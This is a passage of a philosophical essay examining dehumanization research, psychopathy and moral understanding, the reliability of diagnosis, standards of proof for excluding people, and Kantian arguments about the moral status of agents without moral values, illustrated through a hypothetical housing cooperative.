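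To test whether people use "human" the way they use "scientist", Phillips gave each of 413 people one of four descriptions. Jim, a *Homo sapiens*, was either a psychopathic serial killer who tortured his victims or a generous man who had donated an organ to save a life. Xanthon, an alien, was also either cruel or kind. Participants rated how natural two sentences sounded, from 1 (very weird) to 7 (very natural). One described the character as clearly human biologically but, in a deeper sense, not a true human. The other described him as clearly not human biologically but, in a deeper sense, a true human after all.

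The statement that the character was not truly human averaged 4.41 for evil Jim and 3.28 for evil Xanthon. The statement that the character was truly human averaged 4.71 for kind Xanthon and 3.43 for kind Jim.

These results support Phillips only modestly. The scale's midpoint is 4, and the wording is leading, since each sentence is phrased as what readers would "have to say" if they thought about what being human really means. The comparisons between Jim and Xanthon also mainly show that participants noticed the species, because a sentence that begins by calling an alien biologically human was bound to sound odd.

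A second experiment tested the moral sense more directly. Phillips had 412 people read about a man named Jim who shoots and kills a petrol station attendant. In one version, Jim is a serial killer who does it because he feels like it. In the other, he is a teenager with a strong sense of right and wrong who joins a robbery under pressure from friends and fires in a panic. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Jim was not a true human averaged 4.57 for the serial killer and 2.84 for the teenager.

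Phillips thinks the difference depends on what people believe about Jim's "true self", the person he is deep down. Participants were more willing to say that the killing came from the serial killer's true self (4.90 against 2.66). But in the statistical analysis, this belief accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in how much participants denied Jim's humanity. The two Jims also differed in age, motive and past conduct, and any of these could have contributed to the rest.

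People usually believe that others have a good true self. Phillips cites earlier studies in which people credited political opponents, and even members of threatening groups, with a good self underneath their bad behaviour. Calling someone "not truly human" may be a way to deny that they have this good self.

In a third experiment, 700 people read about a Jim who completely lacked one quality, and again rated how natural it sounded to say that he was not a true human. The average rating was 4.03 when he lacked morals and 3.83 when he lacked emotions, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 3.39 when he lacked culture, 3.33 when he lacked curiosity, 2.85 when he lacked rationality, 2.82 when he had no wish for company and 2.75 when he had almost no intellectual ability. Even the Jim who lacked morals scored only around the middle of the scale. Phillips suggests this was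 because nothing in the experiment prompted people to think about his true self.

The Jim who avoids company walks away without making eye contact when anyone tries to talk to him. Most participants found it rather strange to say that he wasn't a true human, so if the members of the cooperative think the same way, they should find it strange to say this about Cy. They might well say it about Ben, but possibly because he seems to feel nothing, which isn't the same as having bad values. In a fourth experiment, with 427 people, a lack of emotion made it sound slightly more natural to say that someone wasn't a true human, though bad character had a much larger effect.

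### Bloom's objection and the morally perfect man

The psychologist Paul Bloom thought Phillips's view stretched the idea of dehumanization too far. In a 2022 letter, *If everything is dehumanization, then nothing is*, he argued that on this view we dehumanize people merely by thinking they are evil, because the ideal person would not be evil. The same would be true of thinking they had any other serious fault, so that "everything from prejudicial attitudes to moral condemnation now falls into the category".

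Phillips illustrates the worry with dogs. Most owners could describe an ideal dog as obedient, friendly, clever and free of smell. If someone thinks Max comes closer to this ideal than Fido, they do not think Fido is less of a dog. If "true human" means "ideal human", then people who deny that Jim is a true human are only saying that he falls short of an ideal.

In the first study of Phillips's *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* (2023), 204 people compared Michael, who had never lied, cheated or manipulated anyone for his own gain, with William, who sometimes had but generally tried to do right. They rated Michael higher as an ideal human (75.7 out of 100, against 56.3 for William) but William higher as a true human (83.8 against 64.8).

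In Study 2, each of 305 people read about only one man, a William who was fallible, morally perfect or evil.

| William's character | True human (0–100) | Ideal human (1–7) | Warmth towards him (0–100) | Able to feel emotions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | 83.8 | 3.60 | 59.3 | 6.17 |
| Morally perfect | 61.3 | 5.10 | 66.8 | 4.75 |
| Evil | 50.9 | 1.48 | 12.2 | 4.05 |

Participants liked the perfect William more than the fallible William, who had lied and cheated, but they thought the fallible one was more of a true human. So people who deny that someone is a true human are not always expressing dislike, and moral criticism of someone does not always amount to such a denial.

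This answers Bloom's objection as worded, but it fits poorly with Phillips's own theory. If being truly human is mainly a matter of deep commitment to good values, a man who has never lapsed should score very high. But he scored only about 10 points above a man who pursues evil in every way he can, and more than 22 points below a man who sometimes cheats. Phillips suggests that people imagine the perfect William as a kind of robot, who acts on good values without feeling anything for them, and they did rate him as less able to feel emotions. A simpler possibility is that they took "true human" partly to mean "typical human", and typical people sometimes do wrong.

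The study also separates dislike from denied humanity only for a man whom nobody would want to shun. The evil William scored lowest on both likability and humanity. Anyone interested in shunning needs to know whether people who are already unpopular can still be seen as truly human.

### Wishing to attack and wishing to exclude

Study 3 bears most directly on that question. Phillips asked 112 people about the average member of twelve groups. People generally admire four of the groups (veterinarians, aid workers, schoolteachers and firefighters), while four have a middling reputation (billionaires, journalists, telemarketers and celebrities) and four have a terrible one (paedophiles, serial killers, white supremacists and psychopaths). Participants rated each group for true humanness, ideal humanness and how warmly they felt towards it. They also rated how much they wanted to attack, hit or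 lash out at its average member, and how much they wanted to avoid, limit contact with or socially exclude that person.

Phillips then calculated how well each of the three ratings predicted these wishes when the other two stayed the same.

| Rating | Wish to attack | Wish to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| True humanness | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Ideal humanness | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Warmth | −0.24 | −0.38 |

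The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. Suppose two participants feel equally cold towards telemarketers and think them equally far from ideal, but one rates them one standard deviation lower as true humans. The model predicts that this participant's wish to exclude telemarketers will be 0.17 standard deviations stronger. If the two participants differ only in warmth, by one standard deviation, the predicted gap is 0.38 standard deviations.

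The wish to exclude someone was therefore tied much more closely to seeing them as cold than to denying their humanity. For the wish to attack, the two coefficients are nearly equal (−0.24 and −0.25). If these figures carry over to the cooperative, a member's remark that Ada "isn't human" adds little to what his dislike already suggests about whether he wants to avoid her. The remark is a better clue to whether he wants to hit her.

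All these figures are correlations, and the study measured wishes rather than actions. Many people who would like to hit a serial killer would not do it if they met one. The study therefore cannot show that people seen as less than truly human are more vulnerable to harm "as a result", as Phillips writes. People who already want to be rid of someone may call him inhuman to justify it, as Maria perhaps did. The exclusion score also combines a private wish to keep away from someone with the very different wish to see him excluded.

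The reply to Bloom has a more serious gap. Phillips controlled for coldness and for distance from the ideal, but did not ask participants how evil they thought each group was. Ratings of true humanness may predict hostility simply because they reflect the belief that serial killers are fundamentally evil. If so, Bloom could accept every result in the table and still say that Phillips has measured extreme moral condemnation under a new name.

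Phillips would answer that participants meant more than that. When comparing Michael and William, they tended to agree that William was in some sense more "humanlike" and to disagree that Michael was, so they seem not to have been using "true" merely as praise. Phillips admits, though, that the studies do not directly rule out a figurative reading. The hero of the film *Crocodile Dundee* speaks figuratively when he tells a mugger "That's not a knife" and draws a much larger one, since he knows the mugger is holding a knife.

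### The criticism by Enock and Over

The psychologists Florence Enock and Harriet Over have a related complaint about how researchers measure dehumanization. They think many of the measures used actually measure ordinary dislike, and so lack construct validity. A measure has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. A questionnaire about narcissism, for example, lacks it if the questions measure self-confidence instead.

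They mainly criticize infrahumanization theory, which holds that people subtly dehumanize outsiders by believing they feel less of the emotions that only humans have, such as hope and remorse. The theory's defenders pointed out that people deny outsiders even unpleasant human emotions, which favouritism alone would not explain. But remorse, though unpleasant, reflects well on the person who feels it, so people who say criminals lack it may just mean that criminals are not very nice.

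*Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) tested this in thirteen experiments with 1,690 people. The first six used the traditional kind of list and partly reproduced the traditional result. For example, participants attributed less nostalgia, hope, regret and remorse to child molesters than to people with no criminal history. In the next six experiments, the researchers replaced the unpleasant emotions with unkind ones. This time, participants attributed more arrogance, contempt, scorn and schadenfreude to child molesters, and these emotions are as distinctively human as hope. The same happened with criminals, climate change deniers and the three other groups.

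Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, examined 152 earlier studies and found that in 79.6% of them the supposedly human emotions were also the kinder ones. Most of those studies therefore could not separate dehumanization from favouritism, though this doesn't prove that infrahumanization theory is false. Bunce and colleagues also report that Enock and Over (2022) found that crediting outsiders with uniquely human emotions no longer predicted willingness to help them once the kindness of the emotions was accounted for.

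None of this directly refutes Phillips, who asked about true humanness outright rather than inferring it from a list of emotions. The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who thinks a child molester is full of scorn clearly sees him as biologically human, but may still deny that he is truly human. Phillips also shares some of the doubts about older measures, and suggests that a low score on them may often mean only that someone falls short of an ideal.

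But direct questions can also pick up favouritism. In their last experiment, Enock and colleagues divided strangers into two meaningless groups, supposedly by how they estimated the number of dots on a screen. Participants then placed the other group slightly lower than their own on a picture scale running from ape to modern human. They are very unlikely to have believed that people who estimate dots differently are less evolved, so someone who rates a person as less than human may only be expressing loyalty to his own group. Phillips's control for warmth reduces this worry, but a single question about warm and cold feelings is unlikely to capture every aspect of dislike.

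### What the judgment can contribute to a case for shunning

Suppose most members of the cooperative say that Ben is not truly human. This is a fact about the members. It may help predict what they would like to do to him, but it gives them no reason to do it. At most, it is indirect evidence about Ben, and only as good as their grounds for saying it.

They may be right, all the same, that Ben has no deep commitment to good values. Someone might then argue:

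1. Ben has no deep commitment to good values.
2. So Ben is not truly human.
3. Nobody owes a non-human what we owe to human beings.
4. So the members do not owe Ben what they owe to human beings.

The second line follows from the first only if "human" has its moral sense. The third line seems plausible mainly because we think of foxes and furniture, which are non-human in the biological sense, but in that sense the line doesn't apply to Ben. If "human" keeps its moral sense throughout, the third line means that we owe less to people without good values. That still has to be shown, and the word "human" adds nothing to the first line except the impression that it has been.

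In *Real Dehumanization*, Smith (2025) defines dehumanization as thinking of others as having essentially less intrinsic value than human beings. This is a judgment about someone's worth, whereas Phillips's participants were judging what someone is like. People can easily move from one judgment to the other without noticing.

Saying that someone is not human is risky even when the speaker means it only in the moral sense, because listeners may take it in another sense. Killmister treats "human" as a social category as well as a biological one, and argues that we can wrong people by trying to expel them from the social category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her view, people in liberal societies qualify for that category by belonging to the species, and human rights come with it. If someone says at a meeting that Ben is not human, some listeners may conclude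 that he has no rights, even if the speaker only meant that he has no conscience.

Without the word "human", the first line can still help justify precautions such as the lock on the fridge. But it leaves open whether Ben cannot make the commitment or refuses to, and it does not show that he will never change. Phillips suggests that flatly denying someone's humanity may encourage violent retribution by leading people to see that person as beyond redemption. Whether Ben is beyond redemption is a separate factual question, which the members would need to answer before permanently excluding him on that ground.

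Anyone who relies on the moral sense of "human" must apply it consistently. A member who would evict Ben because he isn't truly human should be willing to offer the empty flat to Xanthon, and has no grounds for objecting to Cy.

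## Whether some humans lack moral values, and how reliably they can be identified

To exclude Ben on the ground that he has no moral values, the members would have to believe that some people have none and that he is one of them. People who think such humans exist usually have psychopaths in mind. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, trace the idea to the British physician James Prichard, who wrote of "moral insanity" in 1837, and to Hervey Cleckley, who treated a pronounced lack of moral sense as a hallmark of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941).

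Many researchers now identify psychopaths with the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor scores the person on twenty items, giving 0 points if an item does not apply, 1 if it applies somewhat and 2 if it applies fully. *Psychopathy* (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018) lists eighteen of the items in four groups and leaves the other two ungrouped.

| Group | Items |
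|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulativeness |
| Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow feelings; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
| Antisocial | Poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |
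| Ungrouped | Promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short marital relationships |

The maximum score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 in North America and 25 in many European countries, so someone who scores 27 could be classified as a psychopath in those countries but usually not in North America.

Most of the items have little to do with moral understanding. The four affective items come closest, but together they are worth only 8 points. Someone who felt remorse, had deep feelings, empathised with others and accepted responsibility could still score 32 on the other sixteen. Perhaps nobody has had that exact combination, but the philosopher Heidi Maibom makes a milder version of the point in *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy?* (2018). She writes that the scoring does not rule out a psychopath with intact empathy, and that she knows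 of no research on how often this happens.

The Checklist also fits Ben badly. He would get points for irresponsibility and probably for callousness, but he has no criminal record and isn't charming. He could score well below 30 even though other people's interests never move him.

### Telling moral wrongs from broken rules

Much of the early evidence about psychopaths' moral understanding came from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel designed for children in the 1970s. A researcher asks whether hitting a classmate would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and asks the same about wearing pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, by their fourth birthday most children think that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

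In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten others, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The others answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated moral wrongs and breaches of convention alike. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths lack the full concept of a person, and concluded that for them hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking.

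But the psychopaths' mistakes fit that conclusion poorly. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever permitted them. Someone who thinks hurting people is merely against the rules should say that it becomes acceptable when the rules change. These men instead treated conventions as though no authority could lift them. Perhaps they saw no difference between the two kinds of act, or perhaps, as prisoners, they thought it wise to condemn everything. The study also compared only two groups of ten, which is enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations.

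Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 imprisoned offenders, using a forced-choice format that made strategic answers harder. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

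This conclusion is cautious, and the data would not support a much stronger one. A study of 109 people will usually detect a correlation of about 0.27 or more, but it has only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.14, which is roughly what researchers have found with other moral tests. The study therefore makes a severe inability to tell moral wrongs from broken rules unlikely, but it could easily have missed a slight one.

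Passing the test also doesn't prove that someone holds moral values. A lapsed Catholic can sort mortal sins from venial ones without believing in either, and a psychopath might likewise know which acts other people consider moral wrongs. A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* tried to separate people's own standards from their understanding of society's by asking some online participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both.

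### Answers to moral dilemmas

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and asked people to weigh reasons in cases such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. A person who thinks mainly about whether the man will be punished scores lower than one who thinks about the value of a life.

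The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual or less developed moral judgment was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. The two therefore share about 2% of their variation. If people were split into a more psychopathic half and a less psychopathic half, about 54% of the more psychopathic half would also be in the half with more unusual or less developed moral judgment, compared with about 46% of the less psychopathic half. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the Kohlberg tests, which was not statistically significant.

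Even 0.14 may be too high. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to push the man as a sign of moral deficit, so their measure might rate a convinced utilitarian such as Mill as slightly morally deficient.

However, most participants were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and few of them can have scored anywhere near 30 on Hare's Checklist. Only seven samples, totalling 373 people, were of offenders. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, but a serious defect in a few extreme cases could easily go undetected in these averages. Their analysis also left out Turiel's test, so it does not settle the disagreement between the two prison studies.

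Psychopathy was more closely related to what people said they cared about. In a separate analysis of about 4,300 people, it correlated at −0.26 with concern about harm and −0.17 with concern about fairness, while its correlation with loyalty to one's group (−0.07) was not significant. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found a similar pattern among 222 male offenders. The more psychopathic men gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to the other values in the questionnaire.

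People's moral judgments can also differ from what they would choose to do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment in which 102 students said whether a harmful act was acceptable for the sake of a greater good and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. However, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) did find a difference in judgment, with psychopathic offenders being more lenient about accidental harm.

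Psychopaths generally seem to know what morality requires nearly as well as other people do, but to give it less weight. Ben responded similarly to the collapsed ceiling, following the explanation but finding it irrelevant. Although this sounds like rejecting other people's claims, a person who responds this way might be unable to care about them, and might know that an act is wrong only in the way he knows that it is illegal in a foreign country.

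### Whether psychopaths are able to care

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the 2012 prison study, but he infers from experiments described in his *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths do not appreciate the moral rules they can state. Researchers showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether the words automatically triggered negative responses. The words did so in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who responded normally to other unpleasant things. The responses took less than a second, so they would have been hard to fake.

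The inference from psychopaths' automatic responses to their moral beliefs is doubtful, partly because the method comes from research on implicit bias. In that research, people who sincerely believe in racial equality still have automatic responses that conflict with it. Few of us would say that these people do not appreciate that discrimination is wrong. If their considered beliefs can count as real, a missing automatic response cannot by itself prove that a psychopath's beliefs are empty. A weaker response also differs from no response, and only the complete absence of a response would support the claim that psychopaths have no moral attitudes.

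Maibom thinks psychopaths have deficits, but that almost nothing is completely missing. In at least four studies she cites, psychopaths reported as much concern for others as anyone else. She puts little trust in these reports, since lying is one of the traits on the Checklist. When psychopaths watch others in distress, their skin usually shows a weaker stress response than other people's. But being stressed by the sight of pain is different from feeling sympathy for the person in pain, and nobody has a good physiological measure of sympathy.

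Her most interesting evidence comes from brain scans. When psychopaths see people in painful situations, several brain areas associated with empathy are less active than in other people. But in one experiment, in which psychopaths watched someone slap a hand, the activity became normal when researchers told them to feel with that hand. In another, it was normal or nearly normal when they imagined the painful event happening to themselves, but abnormally low when they imagined it happening to someone else. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed that psychopaths at first noticed suffering just as other people did, but then paid less attention to it.

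Maibom's cautious interpretation is that psychopaths can empathise but generally don't. She compares them with ordinary people, who have often avoided feeling for those they wanted to exploit. Slaveholders could be tender towards their families, and many people who buy factory-farmed meat love their dogs.

Psychopaths also have trouble attending to anything outside their immediate goal. Hare describes one who realized on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer. Maibom suggests that someone so fixed on a goal may lose sight of other people's welfare. He seems to lose sight of his own as well, since the man in Hare's example risked prison when he could have gone home for his wallet.

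Her argument assumes, as she acknowledges, that activity in certain brain areas is a sign of empathy. Those areas could also be active in someone who is only following instructions. And a person who empathises only when a scientist tells him to may be no safer to live with than one who can't empathise at all. Still, the evidence makes it hard to say that psychopaths as a group cannot respond to moral reasons. Whether their deficits should reduce blame is a separate question.

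### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen thinks courts should stop using the diagnosis of psychopathy altogether. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that psychopaths are not meaningfully more dangerous than other criminals, or psychologically different from them. If he is right, the hundreds of thousands of assessments that North American offenders undergo each year give courts very little information that they could not get otherwise. He also denies that there is clear evidence of the brain abnormalities that others have cited as a reason to think psychopaths have a neurodevelopmental disorder.

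Defenders of the psychopathy construct make relevant arguments, although not in reply to the book. Sinnott-Armstrong says that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population but commit a very large fraction of violent crime. Maibom is more sceptical but accepts that the diagnosis helps predict who will reoffend.

The disagreement arises partly because Sinnott-Armstrong compares psychopaths with the public, while Larsen compares them with other offenders. Offenders with high scores could be far more dangerous than the average person but hardly more dangerous than offenders with low scores. The Checklist also counts juvenile delinquency, criminal versatility and revoked release towards the score. Since past offences predict future ones, the score could predict crime fairly well without detecting anything special about an offender's conscience. That might not matter to a parole board, but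 it would matter to anyone who took a high score as proof that an offender lacks moral values.

Another defence is that the Checklist wrongly classifies too many people as psychopaths. Larsen himself explored this possibility in a 2018 paper. As Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan summarise it, he suggested that these false positives might hide the moral deficits of true psychopaths, and proposed that researchers exclude them using criteria based on those deficits. This could easily become circular. If researchers remove everyone whose moral understanding is intact, those who remain will lack it, but this will not confirm anything about psychopathy.

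Maibom has a more promising explanation for the mixed results, which is that the studies may combine two groups of psychopaths. Many researchers distinguish primary psychopaths, who have low anxiety and blunted feelings, from secondary psychopaths, who are anxious, impulsive and more often violent when provoked. An average across both groups may not describe either. Researchers can test this explanation by measuring anxiety separately, without assuming in advance who lacks moral understanding.

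### Errors in picking people out

Even if some people do lack moral values, officials and neighbours may identify the wrong people. English law once had a category of "psychopathic disorder". According to *Psychopathy and Outcome in High Security Patients* (2000), men in that category made up 28% of the 4,155 male patients in England's high-security hospitals between 1972 and 1995, but only a minority of them would have counted as psychopaths on the Checklist.

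Two assessors using the same Checklist can also reach different verdicts. Scoring items such as shallow feelings or a grandiose sense of self-worth requires judgment, and an honest assessor could give either 1 or 2 for the same interview. If one assessor scores six items a point higher than the other and they agree on the rest, their totals could be 33 and 27, and in North America only the harsher assessor would call the person a psychopath.

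The risk is greater when one side in a dispute chooses and pays the assessor. If the neighbour who wants Ada out hires someone to examine her, that person can help him without lying, just by rounding up on a few doubtful items. The members would do better to choose assessors who don't know which result anyone wants.

If a trait is rare, even a fairly accurate test for it can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The figures below are hypothetical, and each row covers 10,000 people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag.

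| Have the trait | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged people who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

In the first row, 100 people have the trait and the test finds 90 of them. But it also flags 990 of the 9,900 people without it, so about eleven of every twelve people flagged don't have it. Raising the specificity to 99% removes most of these mistakes, but a flagged person is still slightly more likely than not to lack the trait. If thirty people lived in the cooperative and all took the first test, it would wrongly flag about three of them, and the chance that none of the thirty was a psychopath would be about three in four.

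The members did not pick Ben at random. If his conduct already makes it 20% likely that he has the trait, the third row applies, and a positive result raises the probability to 69%. But if they suspect him because of the insulin, and the assessor also gives him two points for irresponsibility because of it, they are counting some of the same evidence twice.

A second test helps much only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Retesting the 1,080 people flagged in the first row with an equally accurate, independent test would flag 81 who have the trait and 99 who don't, so 45% of those flagged twice would have it. But if both assessors rely on the same inaccurate file, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second opinion will add much less.

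People may also change after an assessment. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks Michael Caldwell's intensive behavioural programmes show some promise in reducing the harm psychopaths do, though he says they do not cure psychopathy.

The effect of age is unclear. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, juvenile offenders show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits. Juvenile offenders may mature, or they may just learn to give more acceptable answers. In the two samples of adolescents that Marshall and colleagues found, the more psychopathic adolescents did slightly better on moral tests, but two samples are too few to support a firm conclusion.

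The Checklist would be slow to reflect any such improvement. At least five of its items, worth up to 10 points, concern past conduct that later reform cannot undo, such as juvenile delinquency or a string of short marriages.

### Mistaking circumstances for character

Most people who decide that someone is evil have seen him do something bad and assumed, without using a checklist, that he did it because he is bad. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of giving too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when explaining what other people do. For example, a man who slams his door after losing his job knows why he did it, but a neighbour who hears the slam and doesn't know about the job may assume he is bad-tempered.

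In Phillips's experiment, people were much less inclined to deny a killer's humanity when they were told that the killer was a panicking teenager under pressure from friends. The members may not know that Ben had worked two nights in a row when he fell asleep with the bath running, or that Ada believes the man next door reported her sister to the police. Ada would still be wrong to torment him, but if the members knew about her grievance, they could see her as a vindictive woman and check whether the grievance was true.

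An enemy's reasons are particularly hard to learn, since asking about them can look like taking his side. So people often assume the simplest explanation, that he enjoys doing harm. Some people do enjoy it, but many others who do terrible things believe they are defending themselves or punishing someone who deserves it.

Even appalling conduct may reveal little about how someone treats people in general. Maibom cites evidence that rapists tend to lack empathy for the kind of victim they choose rather than for everyone. Child molesters, for instance, can be quite empathetic towards women who have been raped. Nobody should leave such a man alone with children, but his empathy for these women counts against the idea that he has no moral feelings.

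Conduct is better evidence of character when it persists across different circumstances. If Ben destroys other people's things whether he is rested or exhausted, whoever owns them, and even when he could be considerate without giving anything up, his circumstances become a less plausible excuse. Members can also excuse too much. A manipulative man will offer a moving explanation for every incident, and after six incidents they should probably give more weight to what he did than to his explanations.

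### How much proof each form of exclusion needs

The more a mistake would hurt an innocent person, the surer the members should be before excluding someone. Suppose that wrongly excluding someone is *k* times as bad as wrongly failing to exclude him, and that *p* is the probability that the case against him is true. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) if they exclude him and *p* if they don't, so they should exclude him only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If excluding an innocent person is ten times as bad, as William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests, the threshold is about 91%.

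Nobody can determine *k* precisely, so the percentages below are rough judgments. They concern only how much proof each measure would need, and a measure could still be wrong for other reasons.

| Form of exclusion | What someone would have to show | How sure they should be |
|---|---|---|
| Private avoidance | Nothing | A member may simply dislike Ben's company |
| Warning others | Particular acts | Good evidence that the acts happened |
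| Refusing trade or office | Conduct that bears on the tools or money at stake | More likely than not for office; a suspicion is enough for refusing to lend a drill |
| Collective ostracism | Repeated harm, after hearing the target's side | About 75% |
| Expulsion | Serious harm that milder measures have failed to stop | About 90% |
| Confinement | Serious crimes and a continuing danger | Beyond reasonable doubt for the crimes, with regular reviews of the danger |
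| Loss of legal protection | At the very least, a complete and permanent lack of concern for others | Near certainty |

Confinement needs regular reviews because nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt what a person will do in five years. Removing legal protection would require more certainty than any existing assessment can provide. With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a test would need a specificity of about 99.9% to meet even the 91% standard. It would also have to establish that the person could never change.

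For most of the other measures, the members do not need to know whether Ben has a conscience. Two witnesses can establish that he threw out the insulin, and the members can state that in a warning without calling him a psychopath. They need hardly any proof to put a lock on the fridge, because if they are wrong about him, they lose only the price of the lock.

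## Whether lacking moral values lowers an agent's moral status

Suppose a perfect test showed that Ben cannot respond to moral reasons and never will. The members would still want a lock on the fridge, but someone might also claim that Ben's pain and plans count for less than theirs, much as most people think a fox's do. This claim about his moral status usually rests on a reciprocity condition, under which we owe an agent moral treatment only if it can, or will, treat others morally in return.

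### Murphy's comparison between psychopaths and animals

Jeffrie Murphy's *Moral Death* (1972) argued on Kantian grounds that psychopaths have the same moral standing as nonhuman animals. Many philosophers deny that psychopaths are responsible for what they do. According to Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, some of them argue that psychopaths lack moral understanding or cannot have full reactive attitudes, whereas Murphy argues that they lack personhood. Denying personhood is a much bigger step, because we might owe someone who misunderstands morality everything we owe anyone else.

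Murphy's title echoes Kant. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that a human being with no capacity at all for moral feeling would be "morally dead", and that his humanity would dissolve into mere animality. A Kantian could get from there to Murphy's conclusion as follows:

1. We owe a being the respect due to a person only if it is autonomous, which for Kant means able to govern itself by moral laws.
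2. A being that moral reasons cannot move is unable to govern itself by moral laws.
3. Moral reasons cannot move a psychopath.
4. So we do not owe a psychopath the respect due to a person.
5. A being to which we do not owe this respect has only the standing of an animal.
6. So a psychopath has only the standing of an animal.

Korsgaard explains Kant's defence of the first line in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*. On her reading, Kant's argument rests on what we commit ourselves to when we choose, not on the idea that rationality is a precious property that makes its owners valuable. A member who decides to bake bread on Saturday believes she has a good reason to do it. She expects the others to leave the oven alone, and perhaps to help if she burns her hand. In effect she lays down a rule for everyone, and she has to accept the rules that others lay down for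 her in the same way. Kant called the community that such rules create the Kingdom of Ends. He left animals out because they can neither make these rules nor respond to them. Ben is an awkward case because he expects people to leave his beer alone, but nobody else's demands affect him.

Murphy was guarded about putting the thesis into practice. Caution would be sensible even for someone who accepted every step of the argument, because wrongly denying that a being is a person is much worse than wrongly treating it as one. If the members respect a being as a person when it isn't one, they waste some courtesy. But if they treat a person as an animal because an assessor rounded up a few scores, they may feel free to do to him whatever they would do to a troublesome animal.

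### Whether the premises are true

The claim that moral reasons cannot move a psychopath is doubtful for psychopaths in general, because in the experiment their brain responses to another person's pain became normal when researchers told them to empathise. In *Valuing Others*, Baxter (2017) defends the narrower claim that "hardcore" psychopaths, those with the most severe lack of empathy and emotional engagement, cannot recognise that other people's interests give them reasons. That may be true of a few people. Kant would have doubted even this, because he thought that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling and described the morally dead man only as a hypothetical case. So Murphy's conclusion depends on a factual claim that Kant himself rejected.

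Even if Ben is such a case, comparing him to an animal may be a mistake. Baxter contrasts wild animals with people who have delusions. A wolf that bites a hiker has not ignored a reason to spare her, because such reasons do not apply to wolves. A man who attacks a stranger because he believes she is a hostile alien does have a reason to stop, but his delusion prevents him from seeing it. Baxter thinks hardcore psychopaths are more like this man, because they have reasons to spare others but cannot see them. Nobody thinks the man's delusion lowers his moral status. A defender of Murphy could reply that the man will respond to moral reasons again once he recovers, while Ben never will. But then the argument depends on whether Ben can recover, and we would also have to deny personhood to people with incurable delusions.

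The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. Murphy's later article *Rights and Borderline Cases* (1977) describes autonomous persons as able, in large measure, to control their destinies by their own choices. Ben can do that. He chose his flat, he decides how to spend his money, and he could weigh up whether to have an operation. But he cannot govern himself by moral laws, which is Kant's stricter sense of autonomy. Yet the rights that Murphy derives from autonomy are mainly rights to run one's own life without interference, even well-meant interference, and these seem to require only the looser sense. If a neighbour rearranged Ben's life for Ben's own good, Ben could legitimately complain even without a conscience.

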